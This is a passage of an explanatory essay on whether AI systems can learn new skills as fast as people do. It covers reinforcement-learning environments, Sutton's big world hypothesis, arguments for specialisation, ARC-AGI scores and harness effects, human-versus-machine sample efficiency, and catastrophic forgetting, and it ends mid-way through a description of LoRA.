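Laboratories now hope that training models on many kinds of tasks will give them general skill at carrying out tasks, as training on a wide range of text gave them general skill with language. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, described this strategy in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). Developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on millions of tasks with checkable results, in thousands of simulated settings called environments. The laboratories expect the model to pick up general problem-solving habits, such as how to keep making progress for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity,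 and to learn new things quickly within a session.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, made an early case that automating tasks would produce a general learner. Before GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, developers got the best results by training a general model further on each task. GPT-3 was large enough to pick up many tasks from a few examples in its input. Barnett and his co-authors thought that reinforcement learning had not yet gone through a similar change, because models trained in a few narrow environments did badly outside them.

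They also estimated how much practice it would take. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. Raising the computing used for reinforcement learning to the level of the largest pretraining runs would require tasks that would take a person roughly 10,000 years, about as much human effort as went into Windows Server 2008. They suggested creating that many tasks by having models re-create existing software from a detailed specification, because a program can check automatically whether the copy behaves like the original.

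Even so, Barnett and colleagues doubted that this would fully automate labour, because a model might finish enormous software projects from precise designs and still be poor at management, or at planning outside software. Their company was hiring engineers to build environments at the time, so they had no commercial reason to understate what environments could do.

As Patel presents them, defenders of the bet concede that training is extremely wasteful. He estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people, which is best read as a rough order of magnitude. But developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. With ten billion sessions, a hypothetical $2 billion training run would cost 20 cents per session. The user only needs the model to learn quickly within the session, and defenders say that more reinforcement learning has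 been making models better at this. Many employees take six months to become useful. If a context window could hold six months of work, a model might learn the job in the same way without any change to its weights.

Customers can share the cost of training a model in a skill that many of them want. But only the joinery firm uses its own way of pricing staircases, so no other customer would share the cost of training, and the model has to learn the method on the job or not at all. The economic argument therefore holds only if the claim about learning within a session is true.

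Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended that claim in early 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had raised an objection loosely based on the views of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (RL). The objection was that a system with the core of human learning ability wouldn't need custom-built environments to learn Excel. Amodei replied, "The goal is not to teach the model every possible skill within RL."

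He compared reinforcement learning environments to the text used in pretraining. As he remembered it, GPT-1 was trained mostly on fiction and generalised poorly to other writing. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and generalised much better. He recalled that a model given a list of house sizes and prices would continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression on numbers it had never seen. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers move from maths competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

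Amodei granted that models need far more data than people do and called this a "genuine puzzle," but he guessed that the difference doesn't matter. A human brain starts with structure that evolution put there, while a model starts with random weights, so he placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. He said that trained models with a context of a million tokens are "very good at learning and adapting within that context."

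The history of GPT-2 is decent evidence that varied training produces abilities nobody specifically trained, but weaker evidence about how far those abilities reach. Lists of numbers that follow a pattern are common on the web, so continuing one is much closer to GPT-2's training than running a company is to fixing software. Amodei said that models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable results to other tasks, though he was a little less sure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

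Patel begins his June objections by observing that models had improved at using computers much more slowly than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item online or submitted a tax return. He mentions several likely causes, including a shortage of good training material with images. He thinks people underrate one of them, which is that such tasks are hard to repeat. A thousand copies of a model can work on the same bug, each in an identical copy of the program, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block the bots. Developers can build imitation shops and email programs instead. This takes a lot of labour today, but Patel expects models to do it eventually, and he thinks computer use may soon be solved.

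Patel sees no such remedy for winning elections. The result arrives after months or years, and nobody can run the campaign again with one speech changed to see whether it mattered. Building a business and winning court cases have the same problem. People who get good at these things learn a great deal from a few ambiguous experiences, which models are bad at doing during training. Patel's test for the bet is whether a model with enough practice on other tasks could have given Lyndon Johnson advice on his 1948 Senate race that was better than Johnson's own judgement.

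This is a good reason to expect automation to reach repeatable work first. It doesn't show that practice at repeatable work fails to carry over to other work, and Patel calls that an open empirical question. The only hint he offers that it doesn't carry over is a remark by Amodei that a model may get worse if its developers train it on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. Patel takes this as a sign that training on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was talking about how much text a model can handle, and a model might struggle with long texts for technical reasons that have little to do with how well it plans.

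Patel's other objection is that even if a model becomes excellent at a job over six months in context, the learning is wasted unless its developers can get it into the weights. He says laboratories use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing to serve users, and that this does almost nothing to improve the models, even though they make their real mistakes while serving users. He compares such a model to a brilliant graduate student whose teachers keep assigning case studies and never allow an internship. He thinks keeping everything in context would not solve the problem, because the record grows with every user. People compress their experience instead, and he thinks this helps them generalise.

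An agent can keep some of what it learns without changing its weights, because its harness can save written notes. Agents with such notes have solved tasks that they previously failed. But notes work best for lessons that someone can put into words. A joiner's apprentice could write down the width of a mortise, but would have trouble describing how hard to push the chisel. Changing the weights could capture more of that kind of skill, at the risk of damaging older ones.

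A model that learned very well for six months and then lost everything would still be a fast learner, so this objection weakens the learning claim less than the objection about elections does. Using the model for work would be expensive, though, because every new copy would have to learn the job from the beginning.

### A world too large to simulate

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think that practice in simulations has a more basic limit, which follows from what they call the big world hypothesis. According to Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta that hosted a talk by Javed, the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way of acting even with unlimited data.

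A courier who could remember only fifty of a city's five thousand streets would never know the whole city, however much she drove. She would do best to learn the district she was working in that week and forget the previous week's streets. If she stopped learning when her training ended, she would be unable to do her job as soon as her employer changed her route.

Faster computers could hold a larger map, but Javed and Sutton argue that the world grows more complex along with them, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts. For instance, a trading firm that doubles the size of its market model faces rivals who have done the same, and their models are part of the market. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* formalizes this argument by placing the agent inside the environment it has to learn, so the agent is constrained whatever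 its capacity.

In August 2026 Sutton used the hypothesis to argue against the industry's growing use of artificial training data. The world is infinitely complex and "any simulation of it is like, microscopic," he said, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix ... is 'a big mistake'*. He also thinks nobody can produce artificial data for other people's minds, which matters for elections and court cases. He wants agents to learn from their own experience of acting in the world, and he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build them. Its goal is a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

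A competing idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, holds that as models improve, their internal representations of the world converge on the same underlying reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* argues that if this is right, simulators learned from data should also converge on reality, and an agent trained in them could move to the real world without further practice.

Researchers who accept the big world hypothesis still want simulators, but ones that reproduce the world's difficulty rather than its contents. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two requirements for them. Making the agent larger should never bring diminishing returns, and the best possible agent of any finite size should never stop learning. Many of the coding tasks now used in training fail the second requirement, because a model can master them and stop learning.

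The hypothesis counts heavily against a system that stops learning when its developers release it. It counts for much less in a comparison between machines and people, because the world is too big for people to learn completely as well. A simulator can also teach something useful without being complete. Pilots learn from flight simulators, which leave out almost everything in the world, but they also have twenty years of experience outside the simulator. Sutton and Amodei disagree partly about whether pretraining on text gives a model enough of an equivalent. The Next Web notes that Sutton's objection is weakest in maths and code, where answers can be checked. The laboratories hope that learning ability will spread from those same fields.

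### Specialists and the no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, doubt that one system should try to do everything. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that even people aren't general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but programs that aren't hard to write play far better. The paper argues that he seems good at chess only because people in general are bad at it. In its account, evolution made people quick to learn what mattered for survival, and people don't notice how much else there is to learn.

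They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This goal is therefore close to AI that learns new skills as well as people do, but they expect it to come from specialised modules and from models that predict how the world will change. They warn against relying on language models alone.

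Part of the case against generality rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. A guessing game illustrates the idea. A lamp flashes red, green, red, green, and a learner has to predict the fifth flash. One learner expects the pattern to continue and another expects it to break. If all sequences of five flashes are equally likely, both learners are right half the time, and no other rule does better. Wolpert and Macready proved a similar result for search methods, which look for the best of many options. Any two methods that never check the same option twice perform equally well on average when all possible problems are given equal weight.

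No single method can therefore be the best for every conceivable problem, and if AGI meant that, AGI would be impossible. But the theorem gives equal weight to a lamp that flashes at random and one wired to alternate, whereas the problems people face come from one physical world and have much in common, such as objects, causes, language and arithmetic. A learner that expects those regularities can do well on all of these problems. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that learns every human skill faster than people do. It applies to human brains as much as to machines, so it can't limit machines to below the human level.

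Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with a fixed energy budget has less energy for each task as it takes on more tasks. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but say it can also do harm when the tasks compete for capacity in the network, an effect researchers call negative transfer. How often each happens is an empirical question.

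Their best example of specialisation is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and owed its gains to being designed and trained for that one purpose. They doubt that a system that could also fold laundry would predict protein shapes as well. Perhaps it wouldn't, but most definitions of AGI require a system to match people, not to beat every specialised machine. They also point to large models that send each query to a specialised part of the network, but such a model is still one system that does many things.

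They have a further objection to language models in particular, which produce text one token at a time. If each step has a chance *e* of going wrong, and a single error ruins the result, then the chance that *n* steps all go right is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

A model that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps will complete a hundred-step task 37 per cent of the time, and a thousand-step task almost never. These figures hold only if the model can't recover from a mistake. But a model can sometimes recover, for example by running its program, seeing it fail and fixing the bug. Barnett and colleagues list noticing and recovering from earlier mistakes among the skills that long practice tasks should teach.

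In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, rejected LeCun's view of human intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis argued that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough, and that their finite memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

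The reply is right about Hassabis's definition. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop could also compute anything computable, so the definition can't distinguish a quick learner from a very poor one. But the forecast compares machines with people only on the things people can learn, so it doesn't matter how small a fraction of all possible problems those are.

Speed of adaptation is a better measure than either side's use of "general," but it doesn't account for how much practice a system needs. Goldfeder and colleagues welcome systems that improve through self-play or by exploring simulations on a large scale. Such a system might master a new game overnight by playing it ten million times. It would count as adapting quickly on their measure, but it would have little chance with something it could rarely practice, such as an election held every six years.

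### What the next skill costs

Much of this disagreement depends on whether learning one skill makes the next cheaper to learn. In an invented example, a company called Alder trains a separate system for every skill, at $1 million each. Another company, Birch, trains a single model whose earlier skills help it learn later ones. Its first skill costs $5.4 million, and its *n*th costs $5.4 million divided by the square root of *n*.

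| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1st skill | $1 million | $5.4 million |
| 10th skill | $1 million | $1.7 million |
| 100th skill | $1 million | $0.54 million |
| Total for the first 100 | $100 million | about $100 million |
| Total for the next 100 | $100 million | about $45 million |

After a hundred skills, both companies can automate the same hundred tasks and have spent about the same amount of money, so someone who counts automated tasks would rate them equal. Someone who had checked after ten skills would have preferred Alder, which had spent $10 million to Birch's $27 million. The companies differ in how much the next skill costs, which a count of finished tasks doesn't measure.

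Costs can fall without the model becoming a better learner. Chips may have become cheaper, Birch's engineers may have become faster at building environments, or Birch may have left the easy skills until last. A fairer test would measure how much practice the model needs to learn a skill that is as difficult as the earlier ones but unlike them.

Such a test would address Patel's worry about elections. Suppose Birch's first hundred skills all involved office software, and the next is winning planning appeals, which a local council decides twice a year. If the model has learned how to learn, as Amodei expects, the new skill might cost about half a million dollars. If it has learned only what office programs have in common, the cost could go back up to $5.4 million, or Birch might not manage it at any price because there are too few appeals to practise on. The costs of the first hundred skills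 are consistent with either outcome.

Even if the cost kept falling, Birch's model might still need far more practice than a person. By the same formula, its thousandth skill would cost about $170,000, which might pay for several thousand attempts at a task that a new clerk learns in a morning.

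## How quickly people and AI systems learn an unfamiliar task

To measure how efficiently a learner picks up a new skill, researchers need a task the learner has not practised. Such tasks are hard to find for language models, because their training text covers much of what people have written down. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, models that play Pokémon already had material about the game in their training data, so good play couldn't show whether they were learning or remembering. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI tests use tasks that the designers invent to avoid this problem.

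### Grid puzzles

In the first two editions of the ARC benchmark, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a puzzle with only two worked examples, in which short red lines act as axes and the test-taker has to draw cyan diamonds symmetrically around them. The test-taker gets two attempts, and an answer with a single wrong cell earns nothing.

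Chollet's formula counts what a learner already knew against its score, but nobody can measure how much a language model knows. The test's designers therefore use puzzles that need very little knowledge. A solver has to understand that objects persist and can move and that some things pursue goals, and has to be able to count and recognise simple shapes. Developmental psychologists call this core knowledge, and practically every person has it.

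People find the puzzles easy, but the average person scores below the 100 per cent that many comparisons list for humans. That score means that at least one person in a group solved each puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average online worker solved 77 per cent of a public set from the first edition, and that the average test-taker scored 60 per cent on the second edition.

AI systems did badly on the ARC-AGI puzzles for years. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the first edition's hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles. The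 team that won the 2025 competition on the second edition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to score 24 per cent, while people had only the examples in front of them.

The best models now score above 95 per cent on both editions, but ARC Prize suspects that practice explains part of this. A laboratory can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the correct solutions and repeat this millions of times. After enough practice, few puzzles are new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours in its reasoning, although the puzzles reached it as arrays of digits and the prompt did not mention the test or which digit stood for which colour. This one example shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that familiarity raised its score.

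### Games without instructions

The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. A model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning. Human testers got the same information, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

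In an invented game of this kind, one key moves a blue square to the right until it hits a grey block. Touching a yellow dot turns the square into a cross, and the level ends when the cross enters a cross-shaped gap. The player has to discover all this by trying things. The first level is easy enough to finish almost by accident. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far, perhaps by requiring the player to touch two dots before entering the gap.

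The designers avoided numbers, letters, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go." They also compared the games with one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. The designers published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

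For the human baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize included a game only if at least two of them completed every level. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes. The often-repeated statement that people solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people completed each game, not that a typical person can finish them all.

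The score depends on action efficiency, or how few moves the player needs. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of moves and takes the one in the middle. With an even number of finishers, it takes whichever of the middle two needed more moves. If that person needed *h* moves and the model needs *a*, the model's score for the level is

S = (h / a)².

Suppose five people finished a level in 14, 18, 20, 31 and 45 moves. The third-lowest count is the baseline, so *h* is 20. A model that takes 20 moves scores 100 per cent, one that takes 30 scores (20/30)², or 44 per cent, and one that takes 40 scores 25 per cent. Squaring the ratio further lowers the scores of systems that try everything until something works. A model that beats the baseline earns a little extra, up to a cap, and ARC Prize normally stops a model that has used five times the human number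 of moves.

Each level is weighted by its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. In a five-level game, a model that matches the baseline on three levels, takes twice as many moves as the baseline on the fourth and never finishes the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15, or 47 per cent. The final result is the average over all games.

An average person would score well below 100 per cent, because people get no points for a level they fail and some who finish take more moves than the baseline. The average human tester scored about 48 per cent on the public games, according to an estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

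Only moves count towards the score. A model can take as long over a move as its budget allows, so the test measures how much a learner has to find out from the game, not how much time or computing it uses.

### From half a per cent to nearly everything

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, with 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize revised the scores in April, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.50 per cent by matching people on the first level of one game in thirteen and completing no other levels.

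OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent two weeks later. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent with its Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with what it calls a Provider Adapter.

The harnesses differ in what information they keep available to the model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it compresses the record when it becomes too long so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

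OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. It found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

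Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort show how much memory matters.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the Standard harness, Astra does much better when it reasons for longer, presumably because it has to reconstruct so much before each move. Reasoning effort hardly matters with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none.

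A harness can also give a system human knowledge of the task. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at zero on another. ARC Prize has shown that a program replaying recorded human moves can get 100 per cent on the public set, so perfect scores there are weak evidence of learning. One such score is claimed for a harness called Tycho on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

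Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapter seems acceptable by this standard because it manages memory and contains no strategy for the games, and Astra got its score on hidden games.

The adapter also allows a fairer comparison with people, because human testers could remember why they had made their earlier moves. This makes 99.9 per cent the more informative score for how fast a system learns within a session. Many launch reports compared it with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but the two aren't comparable because Sol got that score with the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months, which is still a very large increase.

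Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels, and Live Science reports that it used 51.7 per cent fewer on average. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) says both figures come from the maximum-effort run with the adapter and cover only the levels that Astra completed. That run scored 98.6 per cent, so the unfinished levels can't change these figures much.

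Astra cost more per game than the human testers, however. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 a game in total.

Some of the published figures changed around the time of the launch. OpenAI gave journalists a draft that listed Astra's score as 98.6 per cent, but the live page had 99.9. The first is the adapter score at maximum effort and the second is the adapter score at high effort, so OpenAI may only have switched to the better of two runs. Constantin reports that OpenAI also altered five metrics after publication, but these were OpenAI's own figures, not revisions by ARC Prize. ARC Prize will publish scores from both harnesses in future.

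Other companies' models have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent in October 2026, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent. The list doesn't include the harness, but its score for Astra, 99.95 per cent, matches the adapter run.

Weaker models on the same list show that success at the grid puzzles doesn't guarantee success at the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5 per cent on the first edition. On the second, Sonnet scored 83.9 per cent and Inkling 81.7. On the games in the third, Sonnet scored 72.44 per cent and Inkling 2.55. Different harnesses might account for some of that gap, but Inkling evidently can't work out a simple game even though it can solve difficult static puzzles.

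### Could Astra have practised?

ARC Prize worried from the start that a laboratory would train a model on thousands of imitation games. Keeping the real games hidden prevents a model from memorising them, but it doesn't prevent a laboratory from training on imitations. Sample games had been public since July 2025, more than a year before Astra's release, and laboratories were building large numbers of training environments anyway. Nobody can tell from the scores how many similar games a model has been trained on.

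Kamradt's team saw Astra turn unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invent its own shorthand for keeping track of them. This behaviour could reflect learning, but it could also come from practice on many puzzle games. The hidden games are designed to differ from the public ones, so practice is a less likely explanation for a score near 100 per cent, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

In the spring, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. When scores did improve rapidly, Kamradt repeated that saturating the benchmark would not prove that anyone had achieved AGI. His position is consistent with what ARC Prize wrote while planning the test, which was that as long as a gap between people and machines remained, "we do not have AGI." By that standard,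 closing the gap is necessary for AGI but not necessarily sufficient.

### Practice over a whole history of learning

Astra learned the games in few moves, but only after an enormous amount of training. Patel's estimate that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people is about that training. Researchers can roughly check the estimate by comparing how much total practice a person and a machine need to learn the same skill.

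Video games give the cleanest comparison. In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network, a system that learned dozens of Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It practised each game for about 38 days of playing time, while the professional tester in the comparison had about two hours. By 2021 a system called EfficientZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its moves and plan with those predictions, had beaten the typical human score on a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. In six years the machines' disadvantage in playing time fell from several hundredfold to nothing, although the games were simple and EfficientZero used much more computing per hour played.

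AI systems had a larger disadvantage in more complicated games. OpenAI Five had 45,000 years of practice at Dota 2, while a professional who had played for 10,000 hours would have had a little over one year.

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. But some entries to the first BabyLM competition, trained on 100 million words, did better on its language tests than models trained on trillions of words. So most of the larger models' training text goes towards things other than grammar, such as knowledge of chemistry or Portuguese.

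Learner drivers in Britain take an average of about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice, according to the agency that runs the driving test. At 20 miles an hour, that is about 1,300 miles. Waymo's self-driving cars had covered about 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, and billions more in simulation. Waymo used many of those miles to test the cars rather than teach them, and it wanted a much safer driver than a seventeen-year-old who has just passed the test.

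| Skill and system | Person | Machine | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, deep Q-network (2015) | 2 hours a game | 38 days a game | 450 |
| Atari, EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours a game | 2 hours a game | 1 |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five (2019) | 10,000 hours | 45,000 years | 40,000 |
| Language, Llama 3 (2024) | 100 million words | 11 trillion words | 110,000 |
| Driving, Waymo (2020), road miles only | 1,300 miles | 20 million miles | 15,000 |

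None of these ratios reaches a million. Llama 3 would have needed about nine times as much text to reach that ratio, so Patel's figure is close enough for a rough estimate of how much language models read. But it is too pessimistic as a general statement about machine learning, because the ratio varies so much with the task and the method.

Even the language ratio compares a model and a child that have learned different things. Llama 3 was trained on law reports, computer code and medical textbooks, and no thirteen-year-old has learned all that. If its training amounted to the education of a thousand specialists (an invented number), it needed about a hundred times as much text per specialist as a child hears in total. But a child takes in much more than words. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has received at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from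 text. Much of that visual data is repetitive, since a kitchen looks nearly the same from one second to the next, but it helps a child learn what words like "cup" mean.

### Teaching robots physical skills

Physical skills are a harder test of fast learning because a robot can't acquire balance or grip by reading about them. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, while an ordinary program worked out which turns to make. The training took about 13,000 years of simulated practice, and the hand still failed four times out of five on the hardest scrambles.

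Robotics companies have since copied the method behind language models, training one model on a broad collection of movements and then teaching it particular tasks. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that could learn a new task from 50 to 100 demonstrations. A person who has to fold an unfamiliar carton may need to see it done once or twice, so the robot needed perhaps fifty times as many. That is far closer to human performance than the robot hand's 13,000 years.

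The broad training behind such models is also closer in scale to human experience than that of language models. Generalist AI, a robotics company, said in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. That is about five times as long as a ten-year-old has been awake, which is about 50,000 hours. The ten-year-old can do much more with her hands than the model can, including most tasks she has never been shown.

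Demonstrations can teach a learner only so much. In the same month, Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, described a robot model that also learned from human corrections and its own attempts. This more than doubled the amount of work it completed on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso. But the improvement came from further training on each task, which changes a model's weights, as it does when developers train a language model, whereas Astra learned its games without any change to its weights.

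### Whether pretraining counts as practice

How quickly Astra appears to learn depends on whether pretraining counts as practice. Evolution and decades of experience with objects and tools also prepare people for a new game.

What people already know makes a large difference to how quickly they learn an unfamiliar task. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game in its ordinary form and in versions with disguised graphics, where a ladder no longer looked like a ladder and objects no longer stood out from the background. Removing such clues raised the time people needed from about two minutes to more than twenty.

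However, evolution can't have supplied much of that knowledge in detail. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or less than a gigabyte, and only part of it concerns the brain. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Evolution may have produced an excellent way of learning, but the genome is too small to also store what a ladder or a verb is. People learn most of that during their own lives, so childhood is a closer equivalent of pretraining than evolution is, and children learn from far less data than models do, at least for language.

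The forecast is about how an AGI will learn new skills, so the comparison with people should start when the task is introduced, provided the task really is new. An employer who hires a forty-year-old bookkeeper doesn't subtract her schooling from her performance, and there is no obvious reason to treat a model differently. Someone trying to explain why brains learn so much from so little, however, should count all of a model's pretraining as part of its learning.

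Pretraining still matters indirectly, because it determines which tasks a model can learn quickly. ARC Prize argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if their training covers enough knowledge of it and the field offers an exact way to check answers. It finds the need for knowledge strange, since people can reason well about things they know little about. The ARC-AGI-3 games require almost no knowledge of a field, so Astra's success counts against ARC Prize's view, unless Astra had practised on similar games. But when a task depends on knowledge that a model lacks and can't pick up within a session, its developers have to go back to training, where the model learns much less efficiently than people do.

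### From closed games to open-ended work

The games fully meet ARC Prize's other condition. When a player finishes a level, the next one appears, so she knows she succeeded. The same move in the same situation always has the same result. A mistake uses up one move, and the player can often undo it. The designers have also made sure that a person can find a solution within about twenty minutes, and they made the first level easy to help players learn the game.

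Some paid work is a lot like this. A clerk whose firm has switched to new invoicing software has to find out what the buttons do, and she can see whether the invoice went out. Astra's result is evidence that a model that can master an unfamiliar game in half the usual number of moves would also be good at this kind of work.

A department-store buyer who orders winter coats in February faces the same difficulty Patel sees in elections. The results come months later and have several possible causes, and she can't rerun the season with different coats. Skill at working out rules from quick, reliable feedback would help her very little. Good buyers learn from colleagues, customers' remarks and a few expensive mistakes, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that kind of learning.

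Astra's results suggest that the difference between games and real work matters even for tasks done in ordinary software. Astra solved nearly every hidden game but completed 41.4 per cent of the business workflows in AutomationBench. That pass rate doesn't show whether it failed the rest because it learned too slowly or for some other reason, such as losing track of a long job. The games also last minutes, so they don't test whether Astra could build on each week's lessons for months, as a new employee does.

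## Whether AI systems keep and reuse what they learn

Continual learning means improving through successive experiences while keeping earlier lessons. An AI system that can do this can apply what it learned on Monday to a slightly different problem on Thursday. Researchers published five tests of this ability between June and November 2026.

### How new training erases old knowledge

A system could keep a lesson by changing its weights, but the change can damage what it already knew. Suppose a shop predicts delivery times with a tiny model that has two weights, *a* and *b*:

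days = a + b·e,

where *e* is 1 for an express order and 0 for a standard one. At first the shop sells only express delivery, which takes two days, and training settles on *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The shop then adds standard delivery, which takes three days, and trains the model on standard orders alone. Because *e* is 0 for those orders, *b* has no effect on them, and training changes only *a*, which rises to 3. The model now gets standard orders right but predicts four days for express.

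This is called catastrophic forgetting. The model could have represented both facts, since *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would fit both kinds of order, but nothing in the new training pushed *b* towards −1. A language model has billions of weights, and many of them help with several tasks, so training it on one firm's invoices could make it worse at French.

Researchers have known about the problem since 1989, according to a short history in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), and it persists in today's large models. People usually forget more gradually. *Teaching AI to learn*, a Transformer article for general readers, attributes this to a division of labour in the brain between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and with little overlap, and the neocortex, which adjusts slowly.

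Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new ones, a method called replay. If the shop trained its model on both kinds of order, it would arrive at *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, but the shop would have to keep its old data and pay to train on it again. Developers can also penalise changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. In the shop's model, a moderate penalty might stop *a* at 2 and leave *b* at 1. The model would then have half learned the new fact and half forgotten the old one, so it would be wrong by a day on both kinds of order.

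Another option is to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way of doing this, takes a large grid of weights *W* and adds the product of two thin grids, *B* and *A*:

W_new = W + BA.

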